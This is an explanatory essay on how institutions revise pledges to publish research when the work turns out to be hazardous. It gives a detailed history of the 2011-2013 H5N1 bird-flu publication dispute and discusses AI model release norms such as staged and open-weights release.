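# How institutions revisit openness pledges when research becomes hazardous

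## What an openness pledge is and how research becomes hazardous

An openness pledge is a public commitment by an institution to share its results, data, code or models. Scientific journals, research funders, international bodies and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have all made such pledges. Sometimes one of them concludes that a result is too dangerous to share, and has to decide whether the pledge still holds. Biologists faced this problem between 2011 and 2013, in a dispute over two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. AI developers have argued about it in public since at least 2019. The disagreement is at least as much about who has the right to decide as about how dangerous the work is.

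### Why publication is the default

Scientists earn credit by publishing. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described a scientific finding as a kind of common property, in which the discoverer keeps no claim except recognition. His example of a scientist who left important discoveries unpublished is the English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish, whom Aldous Huxley admired as a genius but considered selfish. Merton observed that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when the person suppressing it has no ulterior motive. Under that norm, a researcher who withholds a result to protect the public has to justify the decision.

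The other reasons for openness are checking and reuse. UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, argued in its *Recommendation on Open Science* that knowledge open to scrutiny is more reproducible and reliable, and that sharing spares researchers the cost of collecting the same data twice. It asked member states to keep access to scientific knowledge "as open as possible". Restrictions must be proportionate and justified on certain grounds, including national security, privacy, public order, human rights and intellectual property. The list does not name danger to public health, so someone who wanted to hold back a paper on a deadly virus would have to justify it under national security or another listed ground.

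The journal *Science* has a typical openness pledge. Researchers who publish there must put all data and code in the paper or in a permanent public repository, with exceptions for reasons such as security and personal privacy. *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025) reports that all 2,680 research papers published in *Science* from 2021 to 2024 carried the required statement about data, but only 69% shared data, and only 41% of the papers that generated code shared it. These figures are approximate because they come from an automated text search, and *Science* still did better on code than the two publishers in the comparison. *Journal Research Data Policies in Materials Science*, a survey of 171 journals, found a similar gap in journals' rules, since nearly every journal has a data policy but few have requirements they could enforce. Before asking whether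 a hazard justified an exception to a pledge, it therefore helps to know how often the institution broke the pledge without giving a reason.

AI researchers inherited the scientific norm of openness, and AI companies adopted it with conditions. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes Google's 2019 statement as one of the most notable public positions of the time. Google said it would "generally seek to share" its research, but only after reviewing the potential for abuse. Reviewers weigh how large the benefits are compared with the harms, how unusual the work is, and what could reduce the danger. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI, asks that AI research stay open and accessible to all, but it also calls it prudent to restrict dissemination when misuse is likely and would endanger public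 health or safety. OpenAI's founding pledge is better known and more contested than Google's statement or the Montréal Declaration.

An openness pledge is a public promise, while a release norm is the rule or habit a developer actually follows in deciding what to publish or make available, to whom and when. The two can diverge without anyone announcing a change. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that even in 2019 few AI labs consistently published complete, runnable systems, often for practical and commercial reasons unrelated to safety.

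### What can be open or closed

An institution can release some parts of a research project and withhold others, and many arguments about "publishing" are confused because the two sides have different parts in mind.

The finding is the result itself, such as that a virus can acquire a certain property or that a model can perform a certain task. Publishing a finding can alert health officials without revealing how to reproduce it, but it also shows would-be imitators that the result is possible. The method is the account of how the researchers did the work, and the data are the measurements or records behind the result. Code is the software that ran the analysis or trained the model. UNESCO treats publications, data and code separately and notes that anyone reusing research code generally also needs the data and a specification of the computing environment. This dependence also hinders misuse,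 since withholding one component may be enough to stop a stranger from repeating the work, at least for a while.

AI adds two more things to the list: a model's weights and access to a running model. The weights are the numbers the model acquired in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and modify it. Developers who publish the weights, which is called an open-weights release, cannot take them back. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own machines and answer requests over the internet, which lets it check who its customers are, refuse some requests and cut off accounts. A model can therefore be available to millions of people while its weights, which matter most for control, stay closed.

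### Dual-use research of concern

Nearly any knowledge can be used to cause harm, so the possibility of misuse is not a useful test of whether research is hazardous. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) gives the example of kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes, though nobody blames the manufacturers.

Biologists use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, which was defined by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US federal committee. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) restates the definition as research that, "based on current understanding, can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, crops, other plants, animals, the environment or materiel (military equipment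 and supplies). "Reasonably anticipated" excludes far-fetched scenarios, and "directly" excludes results that would need a great deal of further work before they could hurt anyone. Because the judgement is based on "current understanding", a study can enter the category years after its publication.

A presentation at COGR (2012), an association of US research institutions, showed why these limits are needed. Most life-science research is conceivably dual-use, so the task is to identify the subset that someone could most readily misuse. Its definition was already tighter, with the threat now "significant" and its potential consequences "broad". Much of the argument since has concerned gain-of-function research, a term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, which in this dispute means properties that make a pathogen more dangerous.

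Under its charter, the NSABB gives federal agencies technical advice and recommendations, but it has no power to stop an experiment or a paper. The US health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, who sit as individual experts, while officials from the defence, intelligence and other departments attend without a vote. The National Institutes of Health web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, which includes the board's charter and membership, puts the annual running cost at about $147,000 plus a fifth of one staff member's time. The page lists five voting members and no meeting after November 2024. The charter dates from April 2024 and lapses after two years unless the government renews it.

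In 2012 the NSABB strongly supported unrestricted communication of research, with two exceptions. The first was where others could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, which depends on how soon and how easily they could do so. The second was where the possible harm is so great that no benefit could justify it. This exception would apply even to a remote danger if it were large enough, and it is much harder to apply consistently because it requires comparing a small chance of catastrophe with uncertain benefits.

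It is doubtful that a broad version of the category carries over to AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose extending it, and reword the NSABB's seven types of worrying experiment for language models. For instance, an experiment that disrupts immunity becomes a model whose output defeats the tools for detecting fake content. They also suggest classing powerful generative AI research in general as dual-use research of concern. But the category was useful in biology because it picked out a few studies from a great many harmless ones, and such a broad classification would not do that. The US government's extension to AI is more modest. According to NIH, the government has asked the NSABB to look at computational models and datasets that could enable someone to design a novel dangerous agent or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and to suggest safeguards for them.

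### Between full publication and silence

Whittlestone and Ovadya sort release decisions by what is released, when, and to whom. Most options that institutions have tried or proposed change one of these.

*Delay* changes only the timing of disclosure. Computer security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the maker can repair it first. Delay only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time to build a defence.

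*Redaction* means publishing a study without the details that would enable misuse. The NSABB initially recommended it for the H5N1 papers, reasoning that the world would get the warning without the instructions. But some people need those instructions for good reasons, such as tracking the virus or preparing vaccines.

*Restricted access* is meant to address that difficulty by giving the hazardous details, or a powerful model, only to vetted people or organisations. UNESCO allows this if the responsible authorities define the criteria for access. Somebody also has to do the vetting and keep the material secure. The NSABB reported in 2012 that there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with those who had a legitimate need to know, and that many of the obstacles were legal. Without such a channel, an institution that chooses redaction in effect withholds the details from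 everyone.

*Staged release* applies mostly to AI. The developer releases a model in steps, leaving time between them to look for harm. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019, it did not immediately release the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". The method depends on someone actually looking for harm between steps and on the developer stopping if they find it. Open weights cannot be recalled once released, so a developer that finds harm can only hold back later steps.

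*Not doing the work* comes before all of these. In its July *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) replaced its earlier dual-use policies and prohibited federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. It acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. For AI, Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risk at the start of a project, as medical ethics boards do with studies on human subjects. They concede that this is hard when researchers are building very general capabilities whose uses nobody can list in advance.

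Institutions have fewer options as research proceeds. By the time a manuscript is ready, the result exists, several people know it, and the authors' careers may depend on it. The NSABB concluded that researchers and funders should identify dual-use problems early in the research.

### Why a pledge may need to change

An institution writes its pledge before it knows what it will find. Sometimes the hazard appears in the middle of an experiment. If federally funded work may at any point meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the United States Government now requires the lead scientist to halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. In AI, the hazard more often grows as models become more capable. A promise to share "our models", made when the models could do little damage, also covers later ones that can do a lot. The marginal risk of a release, which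 is the danger it adds to what people could already do without it, also changes with circumstances. Once a capability is freely available elsewhere, the case for withholding it weakens. UNESCO allows for the possibility that a restriction will stop being justified, and that open data may later need to be restricted.

It would be reckless to make an openness pledge that nobody could ever change, but a pledge hardly binds an institution that can change it at will. Hazard is an unusually convenient reason for a change, because the institution that announces the danger usually holds the evidence and can decline to show it on the ground that doing so would spread the danger. Critics of the GPT-2 decision suspected something similar. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that one critic suggested withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. They themselves worry that labs could use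 misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

Universities and companies have different incentives to withhold research. On Merton's account, scientists who don't publish lose the recognition they would have received, so an academic who asks to withhold a paper is usually arguing against self-interest. The more likely bias among academics is a reluctance to admit that their work is dangerous. A company can profit from what its rivals are unable to copy, so its announcement that a model is too dangerous to share may be both true and good for business.

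A *legitimate change* is a change of pledge made by a procedure that those affected have reason to accept, even if they dislike the result. An *opportunistic change* is one that the institution justifies by hazard but makes mainly for its own advantage. Legitimacy depends on the procedure and opportunism on the motive, so the two are not quite opposites. If a laboratory director cancels a release alone and in secret out of sincere alarm about the hazard, the change is not opportunistic, but outsiders have little reason to accept it. A company may also gain commercially from a restriction that a fair procedure would have imposed anyway. Much of the debate is about who decides, because outsiders can often see the procedure but seldom the motive.

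### Four views on who should decide

People who disagree about publishing hazardous research often share values but differ over the facts. Whittlestone and Ovadya attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about how the risk of misuse compares with the risk of concentrating power in a few hands, whether withholding research works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Some conclude that institutions should publish hazardous results anyway, because the benefits of openness outweigh the danger and secrecy would do little to reduce it. Others would leave the decision to the researchers and developers, who know the work best. A third group wants an independent expert body to review the decision, because researchers and developers have a stake in it. A fourth wants governments to set binding rules before the research begins, as the United States did for federally funded biology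 in July 2026.

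## The H5N1 publication dispute, 2011 to 2013

H5N1 rarely infects people. About 60% of those known to have caught it by 2012 had died, though *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that this figure is much debated because it omits people who fell ill but never saw a doctor. The virus did not spread easily between people, and some scientists thought it never would, since it had not done so in 15 years.

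In 2011 two research teams funded by NIH produced versions of the H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team and submitted its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other and submitted its paper to *Nature*.

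The finding was public long before either paper was published. Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a description the press repeated widely. It was too late to withhold the finding, so the dispute concerned the methods and the data.

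In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the NSABB, writes that the White House National Security Staff saw the manuscripts and took its concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which asked the board for advice. The members spent hundreds of hours on the question, all in private. The board had faced a similar case in 2005, when scientists reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus, and had concluded that the work should be published openly.

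### The December advice

This time the board advised against full publication. The authors received its recommendations on 1 December 2011, and the government made them public on 20 December. Zimmer (2011) printed the text in *Should the new flu stay secret?* The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions of both papers but leave out the experimental details and mutation data that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the authors to explain the goals of the research, its possible benefits to public health, the risk assessments they had made beforehand and their laboratory precautions. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), HHS agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors as a request.

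The vote was unanimous. On 31 January 2012, 22 members explained it in an article that appears, with the other official statements, in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm from publishing the details to be unusually large and greater than the benefit. They feared that a person, an organisation or a government would use the papers to develop a similar virus as a weapon. They acknowledged that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before. They also wrote that one team, Fouchier's, had obtained a virus that spread between mammals and remained highly pathogenic (able to cause severe disease), a belief that became important in March.

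The board worried that publication would lead more laboratories to work with the viruses, making an accidental escape more likely. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a later review, describes this worry as secondary to the board's concern about deliberate misuse.

Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, did not expect the details to stay secret. In CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), he pointed out that the details of nuclear bombs had got out too. He wanted to give vaccine and drug developers a head start and allow time for wider discussion, and he called the advice a request to postpone publication rather than censorship. He conceded that nobody knew exactly how dangerous the results were, but said the research was heading in a very dangerous direction.

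The journals had no legal duty to comply. *Science* stood by a 2003 joint statement on publication and security, which called for papers detailed enough for others to reproduce but accepted that journals might occasionally have to modify or reject one, so its openness pledge already included an exception for hazard. Its editor-in-chief, Bruce Alberts, nevertheless said his response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written, transparent plan for giving the missing information to every responsible scientist who asked for it. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, likewise said that flu researchers must be able to get the full details. Fouchier's team still disagreed with the advice but "grudgingly agreed" to cut its paper, and sent *Science* a new version within about two weeks.

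Everyone's consent to redaction thus depended on a channel for restricted access that did not exist. The government said it was working on one.

### The pause and the Geneva meeting

The World Health Organization (WHO) raised a different concern on 30 December, insisting that Fouchier and Kawaoka's research must not undermine the pandemic flu framework its member states had adopted earlier that year after long and difficult negotiations. Under the framework, countries where dangerous flu viruses occur share samples, and those who receive the samples share the resulting benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka had obtained their viruses through WHO's network before the framework existed. Redaction might have undermined the agreement, because a country that had handed over its viruses could find that a US committee had advised keeping the results from it.

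On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on any experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH (2012) said that US agencies that conducted or funded such research would also observe the pause.

The board had been discussing a moratorium in which scientists would refrain from broadly communicating results of this kind until there was a consensus on how to handle them. The researchers instead stopped the experiments. Their letter, as CIDRAP News noted in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, did not mention postponing publication, which the journals deferred separately. The signatories did not concede that the work was a mistake. They wrote that they needed to explain its benefits clearly, and they wanted an international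 forum in which to do it.

WHO held a first meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. It invited 22 people from 11 countries. Most were flu researchers, and the others were involved in overseeing or publishing the work or represented countries where the virus was circulating. They read both papers in full and redacted form under tight security. WHO asked them to set aside the wider social debate and find practical answers for the two papers and the viruses.

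The participants preferred full disclosure on public health grounds. They concluded that redaction would not work for these papers because they saw no practical way to share the details confidentially with the scattered laboratories that needed them. Some also noted that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the authors had removed. But the participants wanted publication to wait for a plan to explain the studies to the public and a review of the safety and security questions the studies raised. The pause on experiments would continue until the relevant authorities had settled the conditions for further work.

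The meeting's report calls this a consensus, but not all the Americans had agreed. Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, reported that Keim, who attended, was said to be disappointed. David Fidler, a specialist in security law at Indiana University, told Butler that Keim and the US government's representatives still opposed full publication. Fidler thought the others had accepted a longer delay in the hope that the United States would change its position.

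According to *US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy* (2012), both journals had been on course to publish partial versions in March. After the meeting, Alberts backed the Geneva outcome and said he would wait. "The supreme court of decision-making on these things should not be me," he said.

### The March votes

A few days after Geneva, the US government asked the NSABB to review revised versions of both papers. The board met on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members questioned the authors, heard from flu experts, public health officials, journal editors and security specialists, and considered the views of the Dutch and Japanese governments. Eighteen members voted.

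The NSABB's members unanimously recommended communicating Kawaoka's revised paper in full, but split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. The majority recommended communicating its data, methods and conclusions after Fouchier made a number of scientific clarifications, provided the paper included no further information that would enable someone to construct a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between mammals. The other six held that the data, methods and conclusions should not be communicated. The NSABB set out the reasoning of both groups.

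| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Do the data immediately enable misuse? | No. The viruses described do not appear to be both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between ferrets. | In Fouchier's paper, yes. His viruses spread between ferrets and appear as pathogenic as the natural strain. Kawaoka's data are less enabling because his team used less virulent strains. |
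| Do the data help surveillance? | They may. Knowing the mutations could improve monitoring, risk assessment and decisions about vaccines, though this needs more research. | Perhaps, but not soon. Viruses in nature may evolve differently, attention to the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and existing surveillance could not catch a transmissible strain before it spread. |
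| What would redaction cost in international cooperation? | A great deal. Preparedness depends on free exchange, and others would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health. | Cooperation is essential, but the world is unlikely to get the full benefit of sharing these data in the near term. |

In the first disagreement, the two groups read the same manuscript and reached opposite conclusions about what kind of virus it described. A later report, NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), suggests how this could happen. Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. It was lethal only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways, and the same was true of the natural virus. From this, one member could conclude that the airborne virus was fairly mild, and another that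 it was as bad as its parent, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Keim himself said afterwards that the ferrets' survival did not completely rule out a danger to humans.

The two groups partly agreed about surveillance. The majority said that the data might help but that scientists still had to validate the idea, while the minority accepted that there might be some benefit but doubted that anyone would see it soon. The groups disagreed about how much weight to give a benefit that was uncertain and probably distant.

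The minority agreed that cooperation mattered but said nothing about how a redaction imposed from Washington would look in countries where the virus was endemic. The cooperation argument was strong, but it had no bearing on how dangerous the papers were, and it would have applied just as well in December, when the whole board voted for redaction.

### What had changed since December

Keim and Fouchier discussed the revisions to the papers at a press conference in London on 2 April, which Yong (2012) reported in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. According to Yong, the revised papers contained no new data but removed some ambiguities, and *Science* had given Fouchier more room to explain the benefits. The NSABB's later report says that the revisions contained new information as well as clarifications, so the accounts don't quite match. The most important correction concerned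 lethality, which Fouchier said the board had misunderstood. He said the facts had been in his original paper but could have been more explicit. Keim suspected that the board would have voted against publication if the papers had come back unchanged.

Correcting a factual mistake is one of the best reasons to reverse a decision, and the members' January article shows that they did hold the mistaken belief, or at least a much simpler version of the facts. The mistake is still awkward for the board, because Holtcamp reports that the members had talked with both lead authors before the December vote. They misunderstood the facts even after speaking with the person best placed to correct them. Outsiders took even longer to learn the truth. Fouchier said he had not felt free to discuss the details during the review, and for months the press and public believed that the airborne virus was as deadly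 as the wild one.

The correction also cannot explain why the board, which had unanimously recommended redacting Kawaoka's paper, later voted unanimously in favor of publishing it in full. His virus had not killed any ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), and the January article had attributed high pathogenicity to only one team's virus.

The second change was unpublished evidence about how the virus was evolving in nature. Kawaoka had said in February that such data, which he and Fouchier presented in Geneva, clarified the threat from the virus. The majority said that the new findings showed why particular mutations were worth understanding. Evidence like this could justify a reversal for both papers. If surveillance teams could look for the same changes in wild viruses, publishing the details had a practical use that had been speculative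 in December. At the time, though, nobody outside the meeting could check the evidence. Fouchier said that part of it would appear in his own paper and part in another study.

The board also received a classified briefing from national security officials about the concerns surrounding H5N1 research. Officials might have told the members that nobody capable of misusing the papers had any interest in doing so, or they might have said something alarming that 12 members thought was outweighed by other considerations. The board's later report lists the briefing but does not indicate whether it strengthened or weakened the case for publication, so the briefing cannot be used as evidence for either account of the reversal.

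The last change was a new federal policy on dual-use research, which the government released on 29 March, the first day of the meeting and the day before the board announced its votes. It required agencies to review the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. Keim told reporters that the policy had affected his view, because for him the danger of the papers always depended on what experiment came next. This fits what he had said in December about the direction of the research. For someone who thought that way, the policy was a relevant but limited reason to reconsider, since it applied only to work with US government funding and anyone in the world could read the papers. It gave no such reason to a member whose worry was that someone would copy the published experiments, because it could not make the two finished papers any safer.

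The board's options had also changed. In December it was comparing full publication with redaction plus access for those who needed the details. When members asked about the access channel in March, officials told them they were still looking for one. Redaction would therefore have kept the details even from the people who watch for outbreaks. A member who thought the research was just as dangerous as before could reasonably have voted differently for that reason.

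### Learning or yielding

The board attributed its reversal to additional information, which it said had "changed the board's risk-benefit calculation" even though the papers still raised dual-use concerns. Kawaoka gave a similar explanation, crediting a better understanding of what his work meant for public health. The record of the March meeting offers some support for these explanations. The majority still held, as in December, that information enabling a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne should stay out of the paper, but it decided that these papers did not contain such information.

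The other account is that the board yielded to pressure. The WHO meeting had rejected its advice, and within days the US government asked for a second review. One of the majority's stated reasons was how redaction would make the United States look abroad. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to the people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought that nobody should have funded the research, also called the decision a practical one. He told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy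 questions, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*.

Berns and Ebright, however, described a plan that could not be carried out, and neither described anyone pressuring the board. Dropping a plan because it is unworkable is different from yielding to pressure. The evidence that anyone pressured the board is mostly the timing and the majority's concern about foreign opinion. That concern was reasonable, because surveillance depends on countries being willing to share samples.

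Foreign criticism and the lack of an access channel affected both papers equally, so those concerns alone should have led to the same vote on each. But six members voted to publish one paper and not the other, which described the more dangerous virus, so at least those six were still judging each paper by its hazard. The other 12 members' reasons are less clear, because they could have voted to publish both papers either because they judged the hazard acceptable or because of the concerns that applied to both.

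The correction about lethality probably changed votes on Fouchier's paper, while the field data and the failure of the redaction plan probably mattered more for Kawaoka's. It is hard to be more confident because one of the main reasons was classified and another was unpublished. People outside the board could accept the result only if they trusted its members. The board wrote in November 2012 that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

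### Publication and the end of the pause

The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, was responsible for deciding the government's position. On 20 April 2012 NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and Sebelius agreed with the board and had told the journals so. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) gave two reasons: the information was directly useful for flu surveillance, and it did not appear to enable direct misuse. He did not mention the difficulty of restricting access. Fouchier's paper also had to wait for the Dutch government's own review under its export laws. The journals published both papers without redactions. Kawaoka's appeared in *Nature* on 2 May and Fouchier's in *Science* on 22 June, according to the timeline compiled by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council.

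The pause on experiments outlasted the dispute over the papers. The researchers had promised to stop for 60 days, then extended the pause after the Geneva meeting to allow for the safety reviews. After almost eight more months, three leading flu researchers called for the work to resume (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). On 23 January 2013 the original signatories and one new one, 40 in all, declared the pause over. Their letter, *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), recalled that they had wanted time to explain the benefits of the research, describe the safety measures and let governments review their policies. They considered these aims met in some countries and nearly met in others.

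The worldwide pause ended country by country. The United States had not finished its rules for funding the paused experiments, so Kawaoka's work remained on hold, while Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund. He told reporters that the group had not waited for the US rules because nobody knew how long they would take.

The signatories argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway. That is a good reason to study the question, but it does not measure the extra risk of making such a virus in a laboratory, which no independent body had measured. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) collected the objections. Ebright called the decision premature and irresponsible, and said that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had dominated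 the year's meetings. *Nature*, which had published one of the two papers, said in an editorial that the pause had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of safety measures, but it too regretted the lack of an independent risk-benefit analysis. Osterholm trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to work safely, but he worried about less careful laboratories that could now read the details, and he did not believe that anyone had exhausted the ways of limiting who saw those details.

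## The view that hazardous results should still be published

Some flu researchers thought from the start that both H5N1 papers should be published in full. In *Don't censor life-saving science* (2012), Peter Palese, a microbiologist at Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, called it unacceptable to control who could see information about the mutations. He was writing in January, when the NSABB's advice to redact still stood. Fouchier and Kawaoka also argued for publication, though more cautiously. People who want AI developers to release open weights now use some of the same arguments.

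### Who needs the results

Kawaoka favored publication partly because flu viruses mutate constantly, and some of the changes his team and Fouchier's had identified were already present in H5N1 viruses circulating in certain countries. In the extract of his commentary printed in Truthdig's *Scientist*, he wrote that it would be "irresponsible not to study" how such a virus could come to spread between mammals. Health officials could use the details to watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines to match them. He also thought that redaction would make the information harder for legitimate scientists to get without stopping a determined attacker, because enough was already public.

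Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus (2012), in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission*, were concerned about the advice governments were getting. Some experts thought an H5N1 pandemic unlikely, based on assumptions from past pandemics. Others expected a virus able to spread through the air to be milder, but Fouchier and his co-authors saw no scientific evidence for this. Partly because the advice was inconsistent, they wrote, countries did not always treat outbreaks in poultry as urgent for human health. They also knew of laboratories that might unknowingly create a dangerous variant and needed the results for their own safety. But Fouchier's team had identified these laboratories from published papers, so it could presumably have warned them privately.

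The claim that the results would help surveillance drew the most doubt. More than a dozen flu experts told *Nature* that the work was valuable basic research and a useful warning but was unlikely to bring significant, immediate public health benefits, according to CIDRAP's *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012). Redacted papers would still have conveyed the warning. In 2011 the main public database received partial genetic sequences from only 160 H5N1 samples worldwide, and laboratories often sequenced samples months or years after collecting them. Ilaria Capua, an animal flu expert in Italy, said that nobody could stop a pandemic this way "with the surveillance we have now".

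In *H5N1 influenza viruses*, Palese and Wang (2012) argued that the danger was exaggerated. Eight of the ten largest studies that tested people's blood for signs of past H5N1 infection found them in between 0.2% and 5.6% of those tested. If so many people had caught the virus without anyone noticing, the usually cited death rate of nearly 60% was probably far too high. A reader commenting on *h5n1 facts not fear* (2012), a virology blog's post about the article, replied that a pandemic virus that killed even half a percent of the people it infected would still kill millions.

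Palese and Wang's best example of the benefits of openness is the 1918 flu virus. In 2005 *Nature* and *Science* published its genetic sequence and the method of reconstructing it, and later research showed that the vaccine for the 2009 pandemic also protects against it. Palese and Wang concluded that the 1918 virus was no longer a pandemic threat and would be useless to a terrorist. This benefit was real, but nobody could have foreseen it in 2005, so the example also shows that the journals were lucky. Palese and Wang also credit open exchange with the defeat of SARS and the development of HIV drugs, but those are weaker precedents because the diseases were already spreading among people.

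Fouchier and his co-authors argued that "nature itself should be considered the prime bioterrorist". Viruses from animals have killed many millions of people without human help. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that Fouchier also said terrorists had much easier options than his virus. Even if he was right on both counts, and publishing would prevent more deaths on average than it caused, the benefits and harms could fall on different people. Scientists would get credit, and countries with vaccine factories would get earlier vaccines. If someone misused the papers, the dead would include people who had never heard of the research, and nobody could compensate them.

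Advocates of publication answer that withholding a warning can also kill people who had no say, if a natural pandemic arrives and the world is less prepared than it could have been. The unequal distribution of losses therefore does not prove that a journal should redact, but it does mean that a net benefit is not enough to settle the question, and that those exposed to the worst outcome have a claim to take part in the decision. NSABB members made a similar point in their January 2012 article, reprinted by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, writing that the life sciences should not leave such choices to "small segments of government, the scientific community, or society".

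### What countries that share viruses can claim

Some of the countries that supply virus samples would have the least access to a pandemic vaccine. In late 2006 Indonesia, which bird flu had hit hard, stopped sharing H5N1 samples with WHO. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had provided, and WHO acknowledged that patent applications had been filed on modified versions of shared samples without the supplying countries' consent. As *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* explains, Indonesia objected that developing countries gave their samples away and then could not afford the products that companies in rich countries made from them.

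The refusal alarmed health officials elsewhere, since nobody can track a virus without samples. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism*, written by four Indonesian scientists and officials including the health minister, defended it on grounds such as a country's sovereignty over its biological materials, and said most developing countries supported it. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* considered the underlying dispute unresolved. WHO's 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework eventually settled it. The framework puts viruses and benefits "on an equal footing", according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*.

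Seven months later the NSABB recommended redaction. Fouchier and colleagues said that withholding information from the countries that share samples would be "a major step backward".

This claim is legally weak because the framework is not legally binding and the two teams' samples predate it. When WHO raised the framework in December 2011, it specifically cited the duty to collaborate with scientists in the country of origin and acknowledge them. Even now the framework handles genetic sequence data separately from virus samples, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*. The moral claim is better, because a country that collects samples during an outbreak can fairly expect to learn what others discover with them. There is also a practical reason to respect that expectation, since the framework depends on countries continuing to send samples. *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework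 Secretariat, Anne Huvos* describes the framework as the world's only functioning system of its kind for public health.

Restricted access could meet an obligation to the countries that share viruses without publication to the whole world, provided those countries were among the recipients. Fouchier and his co-authors drew up a list of recipients that included 16 affected countries and territories, international reference laboratories, companies developing vaccines and drugs, and other researchers. Keeping the results secret among so many recipients would be hard. A shorter list would be more secure, but someone would have to decide which countries with bird flu to leave out. The argument from virus sharing therefore supports full publication only where a confidential channel is unworkable, as the Geneva meeting concluded it was for these two papers.

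### Classified or free

American scientists can also appeal to a tradition that limits the government's power to restrict research, whatever the merits of a particular paper. Its main text is *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan signed in 1985 and which is usually called National Security Decision Directive 189. It covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must use classification to impose it. The funding agency has to consider whether to classify the research before it awards the grant and periodically afterwards. The government may not restrict unclassified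 research or its publication unless a statute provides otherwise.

Under the directive, the administration accepted some risk from open science because it judged that American science needed the free exchange of ideas. The Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use, but a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that little of the substantial leakage came from open university research. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon reaffirmed the policy in 2010, calling classification "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling such research.

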